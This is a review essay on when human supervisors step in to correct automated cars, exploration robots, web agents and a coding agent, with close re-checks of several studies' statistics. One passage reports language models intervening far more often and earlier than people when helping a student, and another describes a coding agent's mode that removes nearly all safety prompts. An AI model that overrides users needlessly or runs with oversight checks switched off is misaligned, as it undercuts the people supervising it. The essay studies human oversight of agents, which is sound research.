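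More importantly for the choice between personalisation and a common setting, the study compared the personalised system only with the ordinary one. If most participants wanted to go faster, a single faster profile might have brought much of the same benefit. In Bhat's experiments, a robot with a good average starting point did at least as well as one that learned about each person. It would be easy to make the same comparison here by giving new drivers the average of the profiles that earlier drivers had taught the system.

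In *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a personalized driving system in a real car on a test track. Seven people gave the car instructions, from direct commands to hints such as being in a hurry. A model trained on images and text translated each instruction into settings for the speed and steering controllers, using a record of that person's earlier feedback. Participants did not know whether the car was running this system or the default controller.

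Takeover rates fell by between 50% and 77%, depending on how direct the instruction was. These percentages match counts of 24 takeovers in 105 trips with the default controller and 7 in 105 with the personalised one. The default controller used fixed settings whatever the person asked for, so some of the benefit must come from the car following instructions at all, rather than from adapting to the individual driver.

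The evidence from public roads is more limited. *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides* (Xu, Adouane and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of drivers who pressed the accelerator because their cruise control was too cautious when overtaking. Its program reproduced the acceleration these drivers wanted, but the paper presents fewer interventions only as a potential benefit. In *Drive My Way* (2026), people rated driving generated by a personalised model. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) deals with discomfort, including motion sickness, but its three passengers are invented profiles.

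### One defensive style or an adjustable one

Using the same defensive style for everyone suits a car that has no information about its driver, such as a rental car. It gives the supervisor time to notice a failure, and it probably suits many people who are new to automation. It also doesn't require people to describe their own driving, which many cannot do accurately.

The commuters' experience is the best argument against making cars more defensive. In the Berkeley experiment, more cautious robots led to fewer needless interventions, but on the commuters' roads an overcautious car caused them. "Defensive" driving also includes several behaviours that people may want in different amounts. Only about 1% of the commuters' interventions concerned the distance to the vehicle ahead. There may have been few vehicles to follow on rural roads, but the car also had a setting for this distance, and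 the researchers did not count changes to it. Drivers may have used that setting to get the distance they wanted.

Some drivers in the 2026 simulator study found the adaptive system confusing. It could display a speed limit and a set speed of 70 km/h but drive faster or slower because of what it had learned. Several people rated it lower overall for this reason, even though they preferred its speeds. It also learned from accidental interventions, and drivers found this learning hard to undo. A setting that the driver chooses and can see would avoid both problems, although it could not vary from curve to curve.

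Neither kind of adjustment should be able to take the car over the speed limit. The limit applies whatever the driver prefers, and a car that learned from the commuters would learn to break it. A person at the wheel decides each time whether to speed, but a car that has learned the habit speeds without being asked. Braking distance is 21% longer at 55 km/h than at a village limit of 50 km/h, which adds to the risk for pedestrians, who had no say in the setting.

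Following distance raises the same difficulty, because a short gap puts the people in the car ahead at risk. A carmaker could let drivers choose freely how gently the car accelerates or how early it slows for a bend, but only let them reduce its speed or lengthen the gap. This would leave many of the commuters' wishes unmet, and they would presumably keep pressing the accelerator.

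## The CSIRO study of novice and expert supervisors

The Porsche commuters already knew their car and their roads, so we can learn little about beginners from their week of driving. A study published in January 2026 by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, examines experience more directly by comparing novices, intermediates and experts who supervised the same exploring robot.

The study is part of a project led by Yanran Jiang. The project aims to record people's interventions in a simulator and train a model to tell good ones from bad, according to its web page, CSIRO's *Learning from Human-Collaborator Actions*. Robots that learn from their supervisors could use such a model. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* points out that existing learning methods assume people step in only when the robot is about to make a mistake.

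### Four tunnels, one intervention each

Jiang's team recruited 11 novices, 11 intermediates and 5 experts. All 27 watched the same recordings of a simulated robot exploring four unknown tunnels, so everyone saw the robot run into the same trouble at the same place and time. A live robot might have taken a different route for each person.

Participants could intervene once in each tunnel, when they thought the robot was in difficulty. They intervened by placing a waypoint, which set the robot's destination and the direction it should face on arrival. The team then ran the simulation forward with that waypoint and compared the area the robot covered with the area it covered when nobody intervened.

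| | Novices | Intermediates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they stepped in | Early | After the robot met an obstacle | After the robot met an obstacle |
| Waypoints | Often faced the wrong way | Often faced the wrong way | Consistent, and led away from the trouble |
| Area covered, compared with the robot alone | No significant difference (p = 0.13) | Larger | Larger |
| Average confidence in their interventions | 7.0 | 4.17 | 6.8 |

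Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot standing still. Experts gave it time to recover and stepped in when it was exploring inefficiently or had failed. One intermediate participant had a rule of waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. This is knowledge about this kind of robot that a novice could learn in one sentence.

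Most people in all three groups put the waypoint close to the robot, but badly aimed waypoints led to detours and slow recoveries. In the first tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognising that it would struggle there.

Interventions generally helped in three of the four tunnels. The exception was the third tunnel, where the robot did better on its own. It had no serious trouble until late in the run, when it reached a junction and chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter one it had not. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The experiment's rules may have contributed, because participants who had already used their one intervention could not correct this mistake. A real supervisor could also have corrected a bad waypoint after seeing where it led.

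Novices intervened earlier than experts and also placed worse waypoints, and comparing the two groups does not show how much each difference contributed to the novices' worse results. The team could separate the two effects in the simulator by sending an expert's waypoint at the moment a novice intervened, and a novice's waypoint at the moment an expert intervened. If the waypoints matter more, telling novices to be patient will not help much, but a warning about narrow passages might.

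The confidence ratings cover only 19 people, because four novices and four intermediates gave incomplete answers. Jiang's team suggest that novices may overestimate their abilities while intermediates are more aware of their limits. The averages fit that suggestion, though they don't show that the most confident novices placed the worst waypoints. Confidence didn't reliably indicate skill, since novices and experts gave almost the same ratings, and the intermediates, who were the least confident, covered more ground than the novices.

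### Checking the statistics

Twenty-seven people each intervened once in each of four tunnels, giving 108 interventions. The analysis of timing sorts these into 12 cells, one for each level of experience in each tunnel, which leaves 108 − 12 = 96 residual degrees of freedom. Degrees of freedom count the independent pieces of information available for estimating random variation, so 96 is right only if four interventions by one person provide as much information as four by different people. The team call their analysis a mixed-design ANOVA, which should keep track of which interventions came from the same person, but the 96 degrees of freedom suggest that the calculation did not.

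Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, explains the error using an example of ten rats, each tested on three days. A researcher who treats the 30 results as independent has 28 degrees of freedom and gets p = 0.045. Because there are only ten rats, the correct degrees of freedom are 8, and the same test statistic gives p = 0.069.

In the tunnel study, the comparison between levels of experience should have 24 degrees of freedom (27 people minus three groups). If the printed F values are correct, the p-value rises from 0.006 to 0.012 for timing and from 0.037 to 0.050 for waypoints.

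The F values would probably fall too. If r is the correlation between one person's answers in different tunnels, the corrected value is roughly

F / (1 + 3r)

If r is 0.3, which Lazic considers modest, the F value for timing drops from 5.35 to 2.8 and the p-value rises to about 0.08. The p-value stays below 0.05 only if r is less than about 0.19.

This makes the study hard to cite in favour of personalisation. If people are consistent from one tunnel to the next, a robot could adapt to each person, but the evidence that experience matters becomes weak. If they are inconsistent, the effect of experience stands, but much of the apparent individual style is noise. The data could show which is true, because everyone intervened in all four tunnels. The correlation between each person's four intervention times would be more useful to a designer than the difference between the groups.

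There is also a problem with the arithmetic. An F value is the variation between groups divided by the leftover variation, after dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom. Readers can therefore recalculate it from the printed table:

| Measure | Effect | F as printed | F from the printed sums of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tunnel | 14.6 | 15.4 |
| Timing | Experience | 5.35 | 5.6 |
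| Waypoint | Tunnel | 35.97 | 11.7 |
| Waypoint | Experience | 3.40 | 3.7 |
| Waypoint | Experience depends on tunnel | 0.12 | 4.1 |
| Area covered | Tunnel | 38.42 | 0.25 |
| Area covered | Group | 2.97 | 0.02 |

The timing figures are roughly consistent with each other. A single misprint probably explains the mismatch in the figures for area covered. The table gives the residual sum of squares as 351 million, but a value of about 2.29 million would reproduce all the printed F values and effect sizes for that measure. No single correction would fix the waypoint figures. According to the printed sums of squares, the effect of experience on waypoints differs significantly between tunnels (p of about 0.001), but the printed F value for that difference is not significant.

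The paper also reports that experts and intermediates covered more area than novices and the unaided robot, with p < 0.001, but that p-value cannot come from this analysis. With F at 2.97 for four groups, no comparison between two of them can have a p-value below about 0.004, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. The degrees of freedom suggest that the unaided robot contributed only one run per tunnel, so a novice who failed to beat it may have been compared with a lucky run.

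The timing result is the most believable of the three because its figures are consistent with each other and with participants' explanations. The advantage of experts' waypoints is plausible but is based on five people. Even if the timing result is correct, experience explains only about a tenth of the variation in timing that remains after accounting for differences between tunnels. Most of that remaining variation is among people with the same level of experience, or within the same person.

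### Two operators who learned to wait

An earlier set of field missions gives more detail on how experience changes a supervisor. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson and colleagues (2022) studied two CSIRO operators who had each taken part in about 100 runs. In six 30-minute missions, an operator could direct three or four ground robots as they searched a course for objects such as helmets and ropes. In six more, the robots explored on their own and the operator only confirmed their finds.

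With an expert operator in charge, the robots found 90 of 96 objects, compared with 81 when they explored alone, and covered about 11% more ground. Seven of the nine extra objects came from one pair of missions, in which only the supervised robots got past a narrow gap. In the other five pairs, the supervised robots found 76 objects and the unsupervised ones found 74.

In interviews, the operators said they had learned to leave the robots alone. One recalled that they used to want to take over because they did not trust the robots, and that doing so in an earlier cave run had made robots roll over and damaged the hardware. Watching the autonomous missions made them more willing to hold back, and one operator recommended that new operators start by watching such missions. This training is easy to provide, and it would suit a supervisor like B, who has never seen the delivery robot turn at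 the wall.

Two operators are too few to show how supervisors in general change. The robots also improved over the same period, so the operators' growing trust was partly a response to better machines. Even with experience, one operator said he felt more need to intervene on a day when robot troubles had put him in a bad mood, although he thought a harder course might also have been the reason.

### When waiting is dangerous

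A robot stuck against a tunnel wall mostly loses time. The experts' patience made sense because the robot often freed itself and a delay did little harm. Suppose q is the chance that the robot will recover unaided. Waiting is then better than stepping in when

q × cost of a needless intervention > (1 − q) × cost of the delay

Suppose a needless intervention wastes 20 seconds, a delay in giving needed help wastes 15, and the robot recovers on its own seven times in ten. Intervening immediately then wastes 14 seconds on average and waiting wastes 4.5, so the supervisor should wait. But in one of the field missions, a robot fell into a ditch and was out of action for ten and a half minutes. If a delay could lose that much time, the supervisor should wait only when the chance of recovery is above about 97%.

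One operator faced such a case during an autonomous mission, when he was not allowed to intervene. He saw a four-legged robot walk into a grassy area and fall. He would normally have moved it away, and he thought that intervening might have prevented the fall.

On the road, where waiting is often dangerous, experienced drivers usually act first. In *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers*, novices took an average of 3.58 seconds to respond to hazards, while experienced drivers took 1.32. *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers* describes this as a common finding with some exceptions, and cites research linking slow responses to crashes. In studies reviewed in *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, novices often spotted a hazard as early as experienced drivers did but took longer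 to respond after seeing it, possibly because they judged it less risky.

These people were responding to hazards on the road, not supervising an automated car, so the comparison is loose. Still, it is a reason not to describe novices as cautious and experts as bold. Experience may mainly improve what signal detection theory calls sensitivity, making experts better at telling trouble that will pass from trouble that will get worse. That would explain why they wait when watching the tunnel robot but brake for hazards on the road. A designer who made every robot more conservative for novices would be treating a difference in sensitivity as a difference in threshold. Helpful changes would also vary with the machine. Novices watching the tunnel robot could benefit from a message that it is still trying to get free, while novices watching a car may need an early warning to act.

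### Letting the robot ask

Almost all participants in the tunnel study said they would help if the robot asked, and two had no preference. When the team asked how help should begin, most participants wanted the robot to request it (χ² = 12.67, p = 0.0018). With 27 people and three possible answers, that statistic means either 16 or 17 people chose this answer.

Jiang's team conclude that novices need the robot to ask explicitly for help, while experts prefer to decide for themselves. They propose adapting the requests to the supervisor's experience. Their test found no significant effect of experience on this preference, though with only five experts it could easily have missed one. The clearer result is that most participants overall wanted the robot to ask for help. That favours giving every supervisor a robot that asks, perhaps with a switch to turn the requests off.

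A robot that could ask for help would still have failed in the third tunnel, because the robot did not recognise that it had chosen the wrong branch and so would have had no reason to ask. A help request is a kind of alarm, and in the Army's gunnery experiment, students with low attentional control did badly with an alarm that missed most enemies. Supervisors who get used to waiting for requests may stop looking for mistakes the robot cannot detect. Requests would then reduce needless interventions but increase missed failures. The tunnel study recorded what people preferred but did not test how they performed with a robot that asked for help.

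The wording of a request also matters. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had people write requests on behalf of a robot and gave the same requests to two kinds of helper in an online game. "Experts" saw information such as room names, labels on robot parts or a guide to the controls, and "novices" did not, so the terms refer to what was on the screen rather than to experience. Experts succeeded in 76.2% of trials and novices in 47.9%.

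So a large gap can appear between equally skilled people just because some lack a piece of information. In a task of connecting two parts with invented names, novices did better when the request also described the parts' shape or colour. Writing requests that a newcomer can follow may be simpler than finding out who is a newcomer. Such requests did not close the gap, however. The writers knew what their readers might be missing, and in a separate test with requests written by language models, novices still succeeded less often than experts (57.5% against 73.9%).

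### Guessing who is an expert

Jiang's team suggest that a robot could estimate its supervisor's expertise from their behaviour during the task and adjust its autonomy and messages to match, rather than everybody being trained to behave like an expert. Judging by the study's figures, the timing of interventions seems a poor clue to expertise. The printed F value implies that the average novice and the average expert differ by at most about 0.9 standard deviations, after allowing for differences between tunnels. If the times follow a bell curve and the two groups are equally common, a robot that judged by the timing of a single intervention would classify the supervisor correctly about two times in three at best.

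Observing more interventions would help the robot tell novices from experts only if its errors came from random variation in their behavior. A patient novice would still look like an expert, however long the robot observed them. This may not matter when the robot is deciding how early to turn or when to ask for help, because it could respond to the person's habits without knowing their experience. But it matters a great deal if the robot treats patience as a sign of competence and gives that novice less guidance.

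Other behaviour may be more informative. *Operator Expertise in Bilateral Teleoperation* compared six novices and four experts who controlled robot arms by hand, using measurements such as completion time, errors, how the arm moved and where people looked. But someone who steers continuously produces far more data than a supervisor who steps in once per tunnel. For a supervisor, the quality of the waypoints is probably a better clue to expertise than their timing. A robot that can judge waypoints could also respond directly to a bad one, whoever placed it, for example by pointing out that it leads into a narrow passage.

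Research on shared control, where software blends its own commands with a person's, also leaves open how much a robot needs to know about a user's skill. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) presents an assistant that raised novices' success rate and made experienced operators more efficient without estimating which group a user belonged to. In *SAPS* (2026), less experienced users seemed to gain more from such help. One expert user, who has quadriplegia, did at least as well with the help as without it but preferred to control the robot directly, a preference that even a perfect estimate of their skill would not have revealed.

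## The web-agent study of when users step in

A web agent is a language model that operates websites for a user. It reads the page, chooses what to click or type, and repeats this until the task seems finished. The user watches in the browser and can pause the agent or take over at any step, whereas supervisors of the tunnel robot could step in only once per tunnel.

The dangers are also different. A web agent can buy the wrong thing or send a message that nobody can take back, rather than hit a wall as a robot might. Whether an action is a mistake often depends on what the particular user wanted.

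In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded when people step in, sorted these people into four styles and trained language models to predict their interventions. They then built an agent that asks for help when it predicts that its user will intervene.

### Twenty people and 400 tasks

Twenty people aged 20 to 30, all familiar with AI agents, each completed 20 tasks. Ten were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000. Participants chose the other ten. The resulting dataset of 400 task records is called CowCorpus.

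Participants used a browser extension introduced in *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025), running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The extension highlights each action it proposes, and the user can let it go ahead, pause it or take a different action. Participants could try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the data may leave out attempts that went badly, which probably had the most interventions.

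On the standard tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the user 1.6. On the tasks people chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. With 200 tasks of each kind, these averages give a total of about 500 human actions, but the paper also reports a total of 1,476. The totals for the agent's actions are much closer, at about 2,640 from the averages and 2,748 in the paper.

Huq and colleagues found three main reasons for stepping in:

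- The agent made an error or got stuck. In one case, it chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product.
- The agent did something the user didn't want. Sometimes it ignored a stated requirement, such as shoes under $100. In other cases, the user had not stated one. People who asked for toothpaste often mentioned a brand only after they saw the agent choosing a different one.
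- The website was too difficult for the agent. Users dealt with drop-down menus and with captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Some also took over in advance to prevent a mistake, especially one they could not undo.

These reasons need different remedies. A question about brands at the start would prevent the toothpaste intervention, and a more capable agent would prevent many of the errors. A captcha stops the agent no matter who is watching, so an intervention there reveals little about the user's intervention threshold. Only the people who took over in advance resemble supervisor B.

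### Four measures and four styles

The team described each participant with four measures. If a user takes steps 5, 6 and 10 of a ten-step task and the agent takes the rest, the user has intervened twice and taken three steps.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Number of interventions divided by all steps | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Intensity | User's steps divided by agent's steps | 3/7 = 0.43 |
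| Position | Average point in the task at which the user's steps come | (0.5 + 0.6 + 1.0)/3 = 0.70 |
| Handback rate | Share of interventions after which the agent acts again | 1/2 = 0.50 |

The researchers calculated these measures across all of each person's tasks and used k-means, the algorithm from the Michigan trust studies, to sort people into four groups. Takeover users stepped in rarely and usually late, and then tended to finish the task themselves. Hands-on users stepped in often and for many steps, alternating with the agent. Hands-off users let the agent work alone. Collaborative users stepped in selectively and earlier, then consistently returned control. Unlike the Michigan types, which describe how trust changes, these groups describe only what people did.

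The measures overlap, which helps to create the takeover group. A user who takes the last step cannot hand control back, so late interventions tend to come with a low handback rate. Someone who lets the agent fill a shopping basket and then clicks "pay" would look like a takeover user, even though they only wanted to approve the purchase. Position and handback rate are undefined for someone who never intervenes, because both involve dividing by the number of interventions or human steps. The researchers must have given such people some value before clustering, and the choice affects how far the hands-off group lies from the others.

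Huq and colleagues call the groups distinct and stable. But the groups average only five members each, and, as with the Michigan types, people may vary continuously rather than fall into separate groups. A better test of stability would be to group people by their behavior on the standard tasks, then check whether their behavior on their own tasks puts them in the same groups. Even that test would cover only one session of about an hour to an hour and a half.

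### Predicting the next intervention

The team trained a model to predict interventions from everything the agent and user had done so far, a picture and text outline of the current page, and the agent's proposed action. The model's output was either that the agent should ask the user or that it should continue. The team left out the hands-off group, which never intervened, and used 1,247 steps for training and 251 for testing.

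Users intervened at 37 of the 251 test steps. A model that always answers "continue" is therefore right 85.3% of the time without predicting a single intervention. To reward good timing, the researchers added a "perfect timing score":

score = σ(c − α × sum of d²) / σ(1)

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The value of c is 1 if the model predicts the intervention at the right step and 0 otherwise. For each false alarm before that step, d is how many steps too early it came. The penalty, α, is normally 0.2.

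Suppose the user intervenes at step 6. The model predicts this correctly but also gives false alarms at steps 3 and 5, which are three steps and one step early. The sum of d² is therefore 9 + 1 = 10, and the total penalty is 2. The score is σ(1 − 2)/σ(1) = 0.269/0.731, or about 0.37. Without the false alarm at step 3, it would be 0.94. An early false alarm lowers the score far more than one just before the intervention, although each interrupts the user once.

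The printed formula cannot be the whole scoring rule. For a model that never predicts an intervention, c is 0 and there are no false alarms, so the formula gives σ(0)/σ(1) = 0.68, but the reported score is 0. Missed interventions may automatically score zero. In that case, the average would have to give some interventions more weight than others, for example by counting each task equally, because the best model scored 0.303 after predicting only 21.6% of interventions.

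### What training on the data changed

The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B on the CowCorpus data and compared them with the original versions and three commercial models. The counts below follow from the published precision (the share of predicted interventions that happened) and recall (the share of real interventions the model predicted).

| Model | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | False alarms at the other 214 steps | Step accuracy | Timing score |
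|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "continue" | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always "ask" | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.151 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 68.1% | 0.293 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 74.1% | 0.147 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 68.1% | 0.262 |
| Gemma, original | 34 | 188 | 23.9% | 0.187 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.303 |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned | 8 | 9 | 81.7% | 0.201 |

The abstract reports a 61.4–63.4% improvement in prediction accuracy over the original models. These are percentage points of step accuracy, and the original models scored very low. The original Gemma answered "ask" at almost every step, so most of its 61.4-point gain came from answering "ask" less often. The original LLaVA was right only 18.3% of the time. Its other figures imply that it gave neither of the two permitted answers at 29 of the 37 interventions, so part of its 63.4-point gain came from giving a permitted answer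 more often.

Fine-tuned Gemma got 214 of the 251 steps right, the same number as a model that always answers "continue", because it correctly predicted eight interventions but also raised eight false alarms. Its timing score was only 0.01 higher than Claude's, a tiny difference in a test with 37 interventions. When the researchers gave Gemini two examples and let it reason before answering, it narrowly beat Gemma on the F1 score (0.318 against 0.302), which combines precision and recall.

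Fine-tuning did help in another way. Gemma and GPT-4o each correctly predicted eight interventions, but GPT-4o gave 36 false alarms and Gemma only eight. On the scale of the bell-curve example near the beginning, where dangerous and safe cases lay 2 apart, fine-tuned Gemma separates interventions from other steps by about 1.0. Gemini separates them by about 0.4, or 0.6 with the examples and reasoning. This measure does not depend on the threshold. The gap suggests that the training data contain information about when people step in, although with so few interventions, chance could still explain it.

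Gemini misses eight fewer interventions than Gemma but gives 51 more false alarms. Gemini is the better choice only if a missed intervention is more than about six times as bad as an unnecessary question.

All three commercial models predicted more interventions than took place, mostly at the wrong steps. Huq and colleagues describe these models as overly conservative, meaning that they predict too few interventions, but the counts suggest a different problem. Similarly, in *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), people and language models could step in while a student solved brain teasers, and the models did so much more often and much earlier than people. An untuned model is therefore a poor substitute for a human supervisor.

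That experiment also shows why imitating people can be risky. The student would have solved six of the 30 brain teasers unaided, but people intervened on these at a rate of 0.37, and at 0.40 when they had full information. The models' rate fell from 0.72 to zero with full information. A model trained on human interventions may reproduce the needless ones. It can also learn to miss failures, because if a user overlooks a wrong date, that step is recorded as one where the agent should continue.

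The test does not show how well the fine-tuned models would work for new people or on new websites. The researchers kept each task record entirely in either the training set or the test set, but every participant did the same ten standard tasks. A model could learn from one participant's record that a certain airline's menu causes trouble, and use that to predict when another participant will step in.

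### A separate model for each style

The researchers next trained three versions of the fine-tuned LLaVA model, one each for the takeover, hands-on and collaborative groups. The hands-on and collaborative versions each had the best timing score in their own group, but the hands-on version also did best in the takeover group.

Two wins out of three are weak evidence for fitting models to styles. If all three versions were equally good on every group, at least two would still win on their own group about a quarter of the time. The comparison is also between specialised models, so it mainly tests whether the right specialist beats the wrong one. Someone deciding whether to personalise an agent would need to know whether the right specialist beats the general model.

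The researchers attribute the takeover result to a lack of data, since this group had only 11 interventions in 131 steps, compared with 37 in 296 for the hands-on group. An average participant produced about 157 steps, so the takeover group may be only one or two people, unless the researchers left out many of its tasks. The researchers suggest that a model trained on people who intervene more often may work better for users who seldom do, because frequent interveners reveal more of the agent's mistakes. If this holds up, a useful compromise would be to pool everyone's evidence about where agents fail and adjust only the number of questions for each user.

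A simple adjustment of that kind might also explain some of the specialists' success. Hands-on users intervened at 12.5% of steps and takeover users at 8.4%, so a model could do better in one group than another just by prompting users more or less often, without learning when users in that group tend to step in.

### The agent that asked less often

Huq and colleagues then put their models into a working agent, PlowPilot, which asks the user to step in only when it predicts an intervention. Four of the original 20 participants and 12 new recruits tried it. After doing the same kinds of tasks as before, they rated the agent on six 7-point questions about effort, control, speed and similar matters. Their average ratings were 36.8% higher than those the original participants had given CowPilot, though the abstract gives the increase as 26.5%.

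A percentage exaggerates changes on a scale that starts at 1. When asked whether they finished faster than they would have without the agent, people rated CowPilot 4.05 and PlowPilot 5.25. That is a 30% increase, but the 1.2-point difference is only a fifth of the scale's range.

The researchers did not assign people to the two agents at random. The four volunteers who returned may have liked the project more than the 16 who did not, and the 12 newcomers had never used CowPilot. The researchers combined the two groups because they found no significant difference between the groups' ratings. But they report p above 0.05 for only four of the six questions. For the other two, they report only that p was above 0.01, which suggests that the groups did differ on those questions by the usual 0.05 standard. With four people in one group, the test could also have missed large differences.

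PlowPilot interrupted people less, and they may have liked it for that reason, though the team attribute the improvement entirely to predicting interventions. Comparing it with an agent that asked equally often at random moments would show whether good timing matters. It is also hard to credit the four styles with the improvement because, although returning participants received the model for their group, newcomers had no earlier record from which to determine theirs.

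If PlowPilot's predictions are about as good as those in the test, it asks the user at roughly one in five of the moments when people would have stepped in. It would then resemble the miss-prone aid in the Army's gunnery experiment, which suited some people badly. PlowPilot's users said they were relieved that they no longer had to monitor the agent all the time. Their ratings do not show whether more mistakes went unnoticed, so a fair test would count wrong purchases and unwanted messages as well as measure satisfaction.

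### Is it the person or the task?

The four styles matter to designers only if people behave consistently from one task to another. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure for this kind of consistency, which the tunnel study and CowCorpus do not. In the study, 73 undergraduates completed the same 16 tasks on a website for managing posts and user accounts. Fifty of them had an assistant built into the site. Half of these could use it as they liked, and the rest were told to rely on it as much as possible.

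Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant, as measured by their messages to it. The intraclass correlation was 0.50, so one person's use on two different tasks correlated at about 0.5. The type of task made little difference. People were no more reluctant to let the assistant delete something than to let it look something up.

A correlation of 0.5 allows an estimate of how much data an agent would need. The reliability of a person's average over n tasks is

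0.5n / (1 + 0.5(n − 1))

It rises from 0.50 after one task to 0.80 after four. This suggests that an agent could learn someone's habits fairly well within a few tasks.

That estimate may be too optimistic. Half of the students with an assistant were told to use it heavily, which would create differences between people unless the analysis accounted for it. The tasks also had no real consequences, so students had little reason to worry about deleting the wrong post. Above all, the study measured how much work people handed over in one sitting, not when they stopped an agent that was already working, and someone who delegates everything may still watch the agent closely.

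### Adapting to users in later studies

*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated users with different preferences. It defined 31 preference settings, including how often a user wants to confirm actions. A language model played each user and hinted at the preference without stating it. Agents that took preferences into account scored 7.6% higher on average for user experience, with gains from 3.6% to 11.6% depending on the model. Language models also gave the scores, which correlated moderately to strongly with human judgements (0.52 to 0.78). The results suggest that agents can adapt to different preferences, but they don't show how much real users differ, because the researchers built the differences into the simulation.

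Telling an agent what kind of person it is working for can make its answers worse. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked for simulated users with and without seeing their profiles. On information tasks, it gave expert users longer answers when it had their profiles, and their satisfaction rose by 0.34. It gave senior users shorter answers, which met fewer of their requirements (2.26 on average, down from 2.61), and they were no more satisfied. A designer who wants an agent to adapt to different groups therefore needs it to correctly identify both a user's group and what that group needs.

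The same benchmark tested a rule for all users that required the agent to ask at least one question before acting. Without the rule, the agent asked a question in 38% of cases. With it, the agent asked 2.4 questions and took 9.5 more steps per case, so even a simple rule applied to everyone can add a lot of time.

Learning from each person's choices avoids guesses about groups. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that uses a developer's past decisions to train a small model of when to check in. At each check-in, the agent briefly explains why it stopped and, where relevant, how this relates to earlier interactions. Such explanations might have helped the drivers in the Porsche simulator who were confused by speeds the car had learned. The agent also keeps hard constraints separate from what it learns, so a developer can set firm rules too. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a system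 that continuously observes the user's screen and learns when to offer help from how the user responds. This provides far more evidence than occasional interventions, but the user has to accept being watched.

Past behaviour can also reveal what people want from a website. *AdaptArena* (2026) tests agents that infer these preferences from records of earlier browsing. An agent that had learned someone's favourite toothpaste would remove one common reason for that person to step in, without needing any information about how they supervise.

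Users can tell an agent how they want to supervise it, provided it remembers. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether assistants remember preferences such as how often to report progress and which actions need approval. One of its settings lets the assistant look things up and make recommendations on its own, but requires approval before it writes a draft, changes a record or contacts anyone. A rule like this is easier to check than a learned habit because it depends on the action rather than on a prediction of the user's unease.

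People may also want to supervise more closely at some times than at others. In interviews for *From Watching to Steering* (2026), users of a coding agent differed in how much they wanted to inspect and intervene. They didn't follow everything it did, and often looked at its record only to answer a specific question. A user who checks one step closely and ignores the next ten would seem hands-on or hands-off depending on when somebody measured them.

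## How users of a coding agent approve and interrupt

The web-agent study covered 20 people for one session each. A company that runs a popular agent can follow far more people for months, though in less detail. Anthropic has published several analyses of how people supervise Claude Code, its software development agent.

Claude Code reads and edits a user's files and runs commands on the user's computer. A bad command can delete work or send a password to a stranger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that such effects may leave no trace in the finished code, so someone who checks only the code will not see them.

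### Prompts, advance approval and the Escape key

In manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. It shows the proposed command, such as "npm test", which runs a project's tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can approve the command, refuse it, or approve it along with similar commands in future. A user who refuses can add a comment explaining why.

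Users can also approve whole types of action in advance. One mode lets the agent edit the project's files without asking, and another, called "bypass permissions", removes nearly all prompts and safety checks. In any mode, the user can press Escape to interrupt the agent and type a new instruction.

Refusing a permission prompt stops an action before it happens. An interruption comes while the agent is working, so it may be too late to save a deleted file but may still prevent 20 minutes of work on the wrong approach.

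### More advance approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

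People who approve more in advance also interrupt more. Anthropic's explanation is that they have changed how they supervise. Suppose the agent misunderstands a request and is about to rewrite the wrong file. A newcomer in manual mode can refuse at the prompt, so they don't need to interrupt. An experienced user who has approved all edits in advance sees the mistake as it happens and presses Escape.

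A rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Suppose experience changes only how often people choose auto-approval, and their interruption rate within each kind of session stays fixed. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approved sessions go from 20% to 40% of the total, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the rest. Such a wide gap is possible, but other causes probably contribute. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. Their turns may also last longer, which leaves more time to interrupt. If people interrupted at a constant rate per minute, turns about 1.8 times as long would produce the same increase.

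Many interruptions have little to do with danger. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about the task (5%). A higher interruption rate is therefore weak evidence of a lower intervention threshold.

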